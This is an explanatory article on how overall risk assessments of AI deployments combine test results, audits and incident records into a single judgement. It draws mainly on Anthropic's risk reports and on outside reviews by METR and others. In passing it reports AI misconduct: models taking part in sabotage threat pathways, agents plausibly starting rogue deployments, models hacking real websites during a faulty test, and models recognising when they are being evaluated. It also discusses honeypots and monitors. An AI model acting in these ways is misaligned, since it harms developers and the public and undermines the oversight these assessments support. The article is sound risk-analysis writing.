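# Overall risk assessments of AI deployments: how many facts become one judgement

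## What an overall risk assessment is and how it differs from an evaluation

An overall risk assessment of an AI deployment, which some writers call a holistic risk assessment, combines many facts into one judgement of how much risk the deployment poses. The facts include results of tests on the model, audits of the developer's security, incident records, descriptions of safeguards, and figures on who uses the system and for what. The judgement is usually short. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible" and supported that rating with about 45 pages of analysis.

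### The basic terms

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A footnote in Anthropic's February report shows how the two interact. If a global catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *pH*. Sabotage by AI models that raised the probability by half, to 1.5*p*, would add 0.5*pH*, or half the original expected harm, even though the act itself, such as falsifying a safety experiment, might injure nobody at the time.

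A deployment is the use of a model under particular conditions. It can be external, giving access to customers or the general public, or internal, giving access to the developer's own staff and the automated systems they run. A model can cause harm before its release if it is deployed internally first, as Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, was. Anthropic used it for coding, data generation and other tasks before customers had access.

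An evaluation is a structured test of one capability, tendency or safeguard of an AI system. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what a system can do, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The word has a second meaning in risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. There, "evaluation" means weighing an estimated risk against a standard of what is acceptable, but AI researchers nearly always use the word to mean a test.

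A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. It usually contains several risk pathways, which are specific routes from a system's behaviour or use to a serious harm. Anthropic's February report lists eight pathways for sabotage, including one where a model corrupts the training data of its successors and another where it skews decisions inside a major government.

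This material appears in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies the release of a new model and gives evaluation results, often with little detail on how the developer obtained them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A risk report gives a developer's overall judgement of risk and the argument for it. Anthropic's risk reports go beyond its system cards by examining safeguards as well as models, covering all the company's activities (including models that only its staff can use), and giving a verdict for each category of risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases new models.

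### Why a test score is not a risk level

In the February report, Anthropic's evaluations showed that Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, was noticeably weaker. The threat model was that individuals or small groups with limited resources might use a model to gain access to known types of chemical or biological weapons. Someone who had only the scores would guess that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous but could not say how dangerous. Anthropic judged the risk from this threat to be "very low but not negligible", a judgement that depends on several things besides the scores.

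It can be unclear how well a test represents real use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of companies that develop the most capable models, says in its guide to third-party assessments that a test of biological knowledge may measure dangerous capability or general scientific knowledge. Similarly, a hacking exercise may reward a talent for puzzles. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

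The risk also depends on who the users are and what they could do without the model. An answer that is useless to a specialist may help a novice a good deal, so Anthropic frames its threshold for known weapons around people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Help counts only if it goes beyond what such people could get elsewhere, so the result can depend on what "elsewhere" includes. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's policy compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same help would look smaller if it were compared with the models that rival companies sell today.

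A model with lower scores can pose more risk than one with higher scores if its safeguards are weaker. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 with the stronger of its two sets of protections, which includes automatic filters on conversations, vetting of users exempt from those filters, and controls against theft of the model. Sonnet 4 had the lighter set, mainly training to refuse harmful requests and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4 is the less capable model, but it might pose more or less risk than Opus 4.6, and it is impossible to tell which from biology scores alone.

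An overall risk assessment also has to account for severity. Anthropic separately assessed the threat of novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make them, but still rated the risk "low" with "substantial uncertainty". That rating was less reassuring than the one for known weapons, even though the model's abilities were the same in both assessments.

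### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Some of what the case required is more fact-gathering, such as attacking the filters and counting the users. Putting the results together is a different job. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separated the two in a 2026 post on third-party risk assessment, calling them fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation produces new evidence, for example by running an evaluation or a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to defeat a safeguard). Evidence analysis reasons from existing facts to an answer to a high-level question. These definitions are based on how he sorts thirteen projects and proposals, and the wording is not his. The table lists eight of them. METR, which appears twice, is a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks.

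| Project | Kind of work | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute | Fact generation | Producer |
| Security testers' attempts to break into a developer's systems | Fact generation | Producer |
| A US government centre's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Fact generation | Producer |
| Apollo Research's tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals | Fact generation | Producer |
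| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Evidence analysis | Reviewer |
| An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case that a model is unable to scheme | Evidence analysis | Reviewer |
| AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which score developers | Evidence analysis | Producer |
| SaferAI's ratings of the maturity of developers' risk management | Evidence analysis | Producer |

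Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both kinds of work, because the skills seem to him very different. He also suspects that in the period of greatest danger, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. An analyst would then be several steps removed from any particular test, and would gain little from belonging to the same project as the people who ran it. For example, he sees no particular benefit in the organisation that writes the overall assessment also employing the people who test a company's network security. He is tentative about most of this, but firmer in his complaint that widely cited papers on AI auditing conflate the two activities.

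METR does both. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR ran its own evaluations and combined the results with the companies' information and published work to set out six key facts. From these it concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but not the means to make them highly robust. Some of the facts came from a red-team exercise at Anthropic that had begun as a separate collaboration, which fits Shlegeris's picture rather well.

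There is still a case for combining testing and assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewers who work from documents see how a safeguard is meant to work, which may not be how it works in practice, and they are worse than hands-on testers at finding new ways round it. The Forum adds that judging whether a test measures what it claims to measure takes deep expertise in evaluation science and in the field of the risk. That weakens the argument that the two jobs need different skills, since an analyst who cannot tell a good biology test from a poor one cannot weigh its result. Shlegeris's point seems stronger about organisations than about people. An assessor need not employ the testers, but somebody on the team should be able to follow what they did.

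Anthropic makes much the same distinction within a single document. Its policy requires each risk report to contain "factual information" (threat models, evaluation results and safeguards) and "risk analyses" (the verdict on each threat, the overall assessment and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks). Classing threat models as factual is debatable, because choosing which dangers to examine takes judgement.

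### Producers, reviewers and outsiders

The table's last column separates those who produce an assessment from those who review one. Producers judge how much risk there is, and reviewers check whether the evidence supports that judgement. Producers do all the purely fact-generating projects on Shlegeris's list, but reviewers can generate facts too. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes replication testing, in which an outside assessor reruns a developer's tests, most often those whose results were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

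The Forum calls the review of a whole argument "holistic review". The reviewer traces the reasoning from test results to the decision to deploy and looks for unstated assumptions and weak inferences. Familiar faults include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and basing a conclusion on an assumption that nobody has validated.

Developers' own staff (first parties) and outsiders (third parties) have both produced and reviewed overall risk assessments. Anthropic's staff wrote its pilot risk report of October 2025, and another Anthropic team reviewed it. METR reviewed the same report as a third party, and also produced a third-party assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report*.

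Third-party involvement does not guarantee an independent check. In what the Forum calls supplementation, outside experts provide knowledge or capacity that a developer lacks, and their work goes into the developer's own assessment. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on whether the developer controls the choice of systems, the questions and the disclosure of findings. Outside reviewers can also have a limited role. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

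### How the risk report arose

The risk report grew out of a simpler scheme that relied mainly on test results. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy came to rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen a model's safeguards. The developer tests the model to find out whether it has crossed one. Other companies adopted similar frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually assess a model's capabilities first and then, if it crosses a threshold, assess its safeguards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

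Safeguards chosen in advance were not enough for one threshold, which covered models able to do a large part of AI research themselves. The worry was misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For this threshold, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case", a document that would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would include evidence on capabilities, the model's alignment and safeguards such as monitoring, together with the overall reasoning.

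In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described overall risk assessments as uncharted territory and knew of no example from another leading developer. The pilot, released on 28 October 2025, was a practice exercise. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had determined to be below the threshold, so the company's policy did not yet depend on the result. Anthropic also used the pilot to test a procedure for internal and external review.

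Bowman and colleagues avoided the terms "affirmative case" and "safety case" in their title because both suggest a claim to have reached some level of risk fixed beforehand, whereas they were "laying out what we see as the existing level of risk". A developer whose argument falls short of that fixed level has no safety case, but a risk report can find a high risk and still be a good report. This makes it easier for developers to be candid, though it leaves readers to judge how much risk would be too much.

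Within months risk reports went from a practice to a requirement, largely because the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but conceded in its log of policy changes that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy required regular risk reports and extended them from sabotage to weapons and automated research.

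Anthropic's current policy keeps the older idea of a bar. Each report must discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds it recommends for the whole industry and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the matching standards. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that particular catastrophes will not follow, which is close to asking for a safety case. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) also looks much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations before the overall assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

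## Fixing the question and the scope

An assessor has to decide which harms, models and uses to include, when to stop collecting evidence, and what to compare the risk with. Any of these decisions can change the verdict, even if the facts stay the same. A developer that assesses its own risk also chooses which risk to report on. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The rating covered catastrophes that Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable through misaligned actions. It did not cover fraud committed with the model's help, or models that Anthropic had not yet built.

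### Harms and uses

Anthropic limits its risk reports to catastrophic risk, meaning harms as severe as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The February report covers four categories: sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's August report has no category for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the report. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a risk report has to deal with them in practice. Events since February favour his view. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic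 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It counted the incidents as evidence of how models behave, but still had no separate category for the damage criminals might do with a model's hacking skills.

What a category covers can also change. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used the word "sabotage" to exclude milder misalignment, such as flattering users, and also excluded harms in which people's intentional actions play a central role. The February threat model included "innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations, but the August one, by Mowshowitz's account, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects because much of the harm in the events that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was incidental, including damage to a training pipeline. The change makes the two ratings harder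 to compare, though it is unclear by how much, since the February verdict referred only to "misaligned actions" and mistakes may never have affected it much.

The choice of uses is harder still, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an assessor must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, yet most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Anthropic's sabotage assessment concentrates on use inside the company. Anthropic expects models to get powerful access there first, to have large-scale computing available, and to be best placed to affect the later course of AI development. It also acknowledges that it knows less about how outsiders use its models. An assessment can miss use by people working for the company too. Anthropic ran 133 million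 chats by contractors with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February verdict had not taken this gap into account.

### One model or a whole developer

The pilot report focused on one model, Claude Opus 4. This makes the argument easier to follow, because the test results, training history and safeguards all belong to one system. But a developer runs many models, with different protections and for different customers. The February report therefore covers all of Anthropic's models, with short sections on a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and on Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

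Most of the analysis still concerns one featured model. For sabotage, Anthropic features Opus 4.6 because it was its most capable deployed model and the one its staff used most. If the strongest model is safe, weaker ones with the same access probably are too. This inference fails where protections differ, so for known weapons the report also examines Sonnet 4, which has weaker protections.

Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report to cover all publicly deployed models, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report covered an internal model called Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic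 does not plan to release Model 2, so the public might not have learned about it if the company published only system cards.

An assessor can also examine models from several developers. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests of thirteen models from companies including Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such tests make models easier to compare, but they cannot show how each company uses its models internally, where Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of its sabotage risk to arise.

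### Evidence cutoffs and later models

An assessment also needs an evidence cutoff, a date after which new findings no longer count. For the pilot report, this was 20 August 2025, the day Anthropic completed the main draft for its reviewers. The report was published on 28 October. Edits between those dates clarified the situation as of the cutoff and did not introduce new safeguards. A fixed cutoff helps reviewers, who cannot easily check an argument that keeps changing.

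With a fixed scope, the verdict becomes outdated during the review. Late in the review, Anthropic saw what it called warning signs in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both showed evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested, which may change how a model behaves. The pilot mentions this in a footnote, but its verdict applies to the early summer.

Anthropic's policy now allows at most 30 days between a report's "coverage date" and its publication. Since the next report may be six months away, a verdict can be about seven months old before another replaces it. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July,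 before the release of Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

A verdict can also cover models that did not exist when the evidence was gathered. The set of models it covers is its scope of applicability. Anthropic wrote the pilot so that the argument could carry over to later models with similar abilities and risk profiles. It therefore left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release, which a new model would not yet have. The argument relied instead on claims that could be retested: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

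Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met its conditions for keeping an old verdict and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, even though both belong to smaller model lines than Opus. A model's size and name are evidently poor guides to whether an old verdict still holds.

An assessment's scope can also become outdated during review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report's claims on automated research cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed separately in April. When METR published its review in May, the claims it reviewed no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model.

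### Marginal and absolute risk

For each category, the February report discusses two levels of risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Marginal and absolute risk can be far apart. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together create a 10% chance each year of a catastrophic attack. If company A withdrew its model, nearly all the would-be attackers would switch to the other four, and the chance would fall only to 9.5%. A's marginal risk is therefore half a percentage point, but its absolute risk is 10%, because every company already has models and practices like A's. The same is true of the other four, so all five could truthfully report a small marginal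 risk while the public faced a 10% chance of an attack every year.

Now suppose that A alone improves its safeguards, to a standard that would bring the chance down to 1% if everyone adopted it. The attackers go elsewhere and the real chance stays near 9.5%. A's marginal risk is close to zero and its absolute risk is 1%, and neither number describes the danger the world is in. "Absolute" risk in this sense is hypothetical. It is a test of whether a company's practices would be good enough for everyone. (Anthropic's policy also uses the term for residual risk.)

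How much the two differ depends on whether one company's model can substitute for another's. An attacker can switch to another company's model, but if a model sabotages its own developer, a rival's model would not have done it instead. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 2% yearly risk of such sabotage. The chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Without company A, it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, so A's marginal risk is 1.8 percentage points. That is more than three times A's marginal risk in the first example, where the total was similar.

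Anthropic argues for considering marginal risk because one developer's restraint may not help. If it paused while others went ahead, the argument goes, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The weak point is that the policy's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", when some of those risks may be avoidable. Mowshowitz suggests that one plausible reason for keeping Model 2 internal is that a release might accelerate other developers. If releases do have that effect, the releasing company should count part of its rivals' risk as its own.

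The policy limits how Anthropic can use the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and describe its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on the marginal argument, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

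### Current risk and preparedness

An assessor can ask whether a developer handles its present risks adequately, or whether it is on track to handle later ones. Shlegeris classes nine of his thirteen projects as concerned only with the present. He thinks current risks are inconsequential and will probably stay that way until shortly before they become severe. A long run of low ratings would then give very little warning. Assessing preparedness for later risks avoids that problem, but the assessor has to take positions on how AI will develop and which threats will matter. Readers who reject those assumptions have little reason to accept the verdict.

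Anthropic's reports mostly assess present risk. As Mowshowitz points out, the August assessment of misalignment covers only existing models, though it includes the ways they could make later models misaligned. He would like projections too, but does not press the point in a document that already runs to 186 pages. The case for projections is fairly strong. He thinks the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases, and Anthropic's risk reports on those two models appeared about two months apart. A developer that waited for a rating to rise before it began improving its safeguards might not have finished in time.

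Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview has a section on extrapolating to future models and another on observations that could change the assessment. The second is a sensible compromise because readers can use a list of warning signs to judge when to stop trusting the verdict, and Anthropic doesn't have to predict when those signs will appear.

### Threat models and pathways

A category such as "sabotage" is too broad to assess directly, so assessors break it down. For each category, Anthropic describes the threat, AI's role in it, how bad the result could be, how likely it is, and why the threat deserves priority. It then discusses specific pathways, covering those for sabotage in the most detail.

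Shanghai AI Laboratory divides a risk into three components. The 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applies this scheme to self-replication, in which a model installs a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The deployment environment includes the computing resources, the network and the security controls. The threat source is what causes the loss of control, such as badly specified goals or inadequate oversight. The enabling capability consists of the skills the model would need, including coding, reasoning and acting as an agent.

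Anthropic does not sort its categories this way, but they fit if "threat source" can include people. The entries below draw on the February report and the current policy.

| Anthropic's category | Environment | Threat source | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An organisation that gives the model powerful access | Dangerous goals, or mistakes | Long technical tasks, carried out unnoticed |
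| Automated research | Fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power | People who control the research, or AI with dangerous goals | The work of a large team of leading researchers |
| Known weapons | Products on sale, or a stolen model | Individuals or small groups with basic technical training | Significant help with making and using a known agent |
| Novel weapons | Products on sale, or a stolen model | Well-resourced teams | Expertise that only a few hundred specialists have |

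Anthropic's scheme sets out which dangers Anthropic thinks matter most, while the Shanghai scheme is a method for examining a danger once someone has chosen it. The Laboratory's own list of dangers is longer, with seven areas, including cyber offence and persuasion, which Anthropic's four categories leave out. In the three-part division, a capability test covers only the last part. A developer changes the first part when it gives the same model access to more of its systems.

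A precise threat model can become too narrow. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons is whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one, since a model might help a weapons team in some other way.

### Pathways that nobody listed

Ruling out every listed pathway does not rule out the unlisted ones. Anthropic answers that its eight sabotage pathways are "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. The pathways are intermediate events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the relevant risk to involve one of these pathways, or something similar that the same safeguards and limitations would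 address. If so, a short list can cover a very large number of possible catastrophes, because many of them would depend on the same intermediate events.

The August report divides the total expected harm from misalignment into three parts: harm that arises naturally through the eight pathways, harm that arises naturally through other pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. Harm through other pathways needs its own argument, because the total can be high even if the eight contribute nothing. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient to keep this harm low.

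Mowshowitz disagrees, though he thinks the list itself is not bad. Machine learning developers judge a model on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of its training, because success on familiar examples shows little about unfamiliar ones. He thinks Anthropic's success against its eight pathways likewise shows little about how it would handle a surprise, because it had thought explicitly about how to handle those eight.

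His objection is weaker where a safeguard works regardless of what the model is trying to do. A monitor that reads every action might catch a plan nobody had imagined. But he also gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. None of the eight pathways covers harm done during a faulty test.

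The list has also changed between reports, from nine pathways in the pilot to eight in February, six in April and eight again in August. After the pilot, Anthropic dropped the pathway in which a model sabotages its developer by leaking proprietary information. It had called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, and also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. Leaving it out may well be right, but the omission shows that the list reflects a judgement about what matters and is not exhaustive.

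Older industries have systematic methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers developed, a team takes each step of a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". For a model that writes training data for its successor, "more" might mean that it produces too much of one kind of example, and "other than" that its data ends up in a different model. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each component and traces what would happen if it failed. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Each method tends to find hazards that the others miss. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, recommends that developers use several overlapping techniques, because they cannot rely on narrow threat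 modelling or on years of precedent. It also suggests borrowing threat models from cybersecurity, biosecurity and the study of disinformation.

These methods need a description of the system in normal operation, which a chemical plant's drawings provide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other software around it. A team therefore cannot go through every step in the same way. Mowshowitz's comparison suggests a further check, in which a separate group writes its own list of pathways without showing it to the people who design the safeguards. An assessor could then see how many of the new pathways those safeguards would stop.

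## Grading each piece of evidence

After listing the risk pathways, an assessor needs evidence on whether the model could follow each one, whether it would, and what would stop it. Some of that evidence will be strong and some nearly worthless, and the assessor often can't tell which from the result alone. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too.

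### Kinds of evidence

The table lists seven kinds of evidence used in overall assessments. The least familiar is probably the alignment audit, which checks a model's behaviour for signs of dangerous goals or dishonesty, often by placing the model in staged situations.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model can do at least this much | Whether better tools or prompts would get more out of it |
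| Alignment audit | Bad behaviour, when it occurs | Whether a model that behaved well would do so elsewhere |
| Trial with human participants | How much a model helps certain people with certain tasks | The effect on other people, and of later models |
| Incident record | What has gone wrong in real use | How much went wrong unnoticed |
| Usage data | How many people use a model, and through which products | What they intend |
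| Staff testimony | Practices and worries that no log contains | Whether staff know, and tell, everything |
| Continuity with earlier models | A new model resembles one with a long record | New abilities or new kinds of behaviour |

Capability tests differ in how much effort they take and how strong their evidence is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think would-be attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the attack in a harmless form, with and without the model. Simulations take more time and expertise, but they don't depend on experts having picked the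 right bottleneck. The Forum suggests moving on to the more demanding approaches when the simpler ones cannot rule out danger.

Passing a capability test shows that a model has a capability, but failing doesn't show that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make a similar point about "honeypots", which are staged chances to do harm without apparent risk of discovery. They argue that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model but can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned. That seems slightly too strong, since a clean result from an audit that rarely missed anything would be quite good evidence, although it is hard to know how often an audit misses something.

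Incident records describe real use, but a developer can only record what it notices. Anthropic learned only in a later review that its models had hacked real websites. If a developer examines 300,000 sessions and finds no serious incident, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about three divided by the number of sessions, or one in 100,000. If the developer's reviewers would notice only a third of incidents, the limit rises to about one in 33,000, and neither limit rules out a single incident severe enough to be a catastrophe.

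Usage data help an assessor judge how much a known weakness matters. A filter missing from 133 million chats, as with Anthropic's contractors, is a bigger problem than one missing from a hundred. But the data cover only the developer's own systems, so they are no help once somebody has stolen a model.

Staff can report things that no test measures. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This is a serious warning from someone close to the work, but it is one person's judgement and includes no figure for how often the problem occurs. Outsiders may also have no way to check it.

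When a new model closely resembles earlier ones, an assessor can use their long record of safe use as evidence, but small differences can add up. Suppose someone examines one model in depth, and the developer then accepts each of the next five because it resembles its predecessor. If each is 10% more capable than the last, by some measure, the fifth is 61% more capable than the model that was examined in depth. Comparing each new model with that original would avoid the problem.

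### Relevance, reliability and consistency

Food safety experts have long had to grade mixed evidence, such as animal experiments, population studies and computer models that all bear on the same chemical. Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach*, set out how assessors at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) should do it. The assessors assemble the evidence into groups of similar type, weigh it, and then integrate it into an answer. They consider three properties:

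- Reliability is the extent to which the information is correct. Both systematic bias and random error reduce it.
- Relevance is how much the evidence would contribute to answering the question if it were fully reliable.
- Consistency is the extent to which different pieces of evidence give compatible answers.

The "if" in the definition of relevance stops an assessor from assuming that a well-run study is also relevant. A multiple-choice biology test can be very reliable, giving nearly the same score each time, and still be weak evidence of whether a beginner could carry out the experiment.

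*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria specifically for AI tests. A test should be realistic, specific to the risk, sensitive to changes in performance, and rigorous as a measurement. Realism and specificity fall roughly under relevance, and sensitivity and rigour under reliability. A test that every new model passes, or that every model fails, is not sensitive, and another result from it adds almost no information.

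EFSA's guidance also separates evidence that can answer a question alone from evidence that is useful only in combination. To judge the risk from a chemical, an assessor needs to know both how toxic it is and how much of it people consume, so more toxicity studies cannot make up for a lack of consumption data. Similarly, more tests of what a model knows about biology cannot replace a test of the filters meant to block dangerous answers.

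When findings disagree, the guidance warns against simply dismissing the awkward one. Differences in reliability or relevance may explain the conflict. If they don't, the question may be too vague and need to be split in two.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and its result is easy to misread. The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion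 of the three core tasks, which four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved.

The trial has little obvious bias. The researchers assigned people at random, registered the trial in advance, and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model. Its weak point is random error. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

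Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, but a large multiple is unlikely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but other results also suggest that models helped. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

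The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about subtler effects. An assessor would therefore be wrong to summarise the results as "no uplift".

The trial's relevance to present risk depends on which model and which user the assessor has in mind. Anthropic's threat model for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training. Of the trial's participants, 81% were undergraduates and half were from biological sciences. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic's February report covers, and they ran without safety classifiers. The trial is a good match for that model and those users, but it did not test Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or Opus 5, which Anthropic has produced since.

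The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into a complete project, so a real attempt would be harder. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

In toxicology, "read-across" means using data on one substance to fill a gap in the data on a similar one. Applying the trial's results to a 2026 model is a kind of read-across. It works badly because the newer models are more capable, and capability is the property in question. The trial can serve as a baseline for 2025, but it is weak evidence that today's models give beginners little help.

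The trial also appears to conflict with biology benchmarks, on which leading models have outperformed experts. A plausible explanation from Hong and colleagues is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The benchmarks therefore test a model's knowledge without testing what a beginner can do with the model, as the trial did. An assessor of novice misuse should give more weight to evidence like the trial's, but for well-trained users the benchmarks may be the better guide.

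### Weak elicitation

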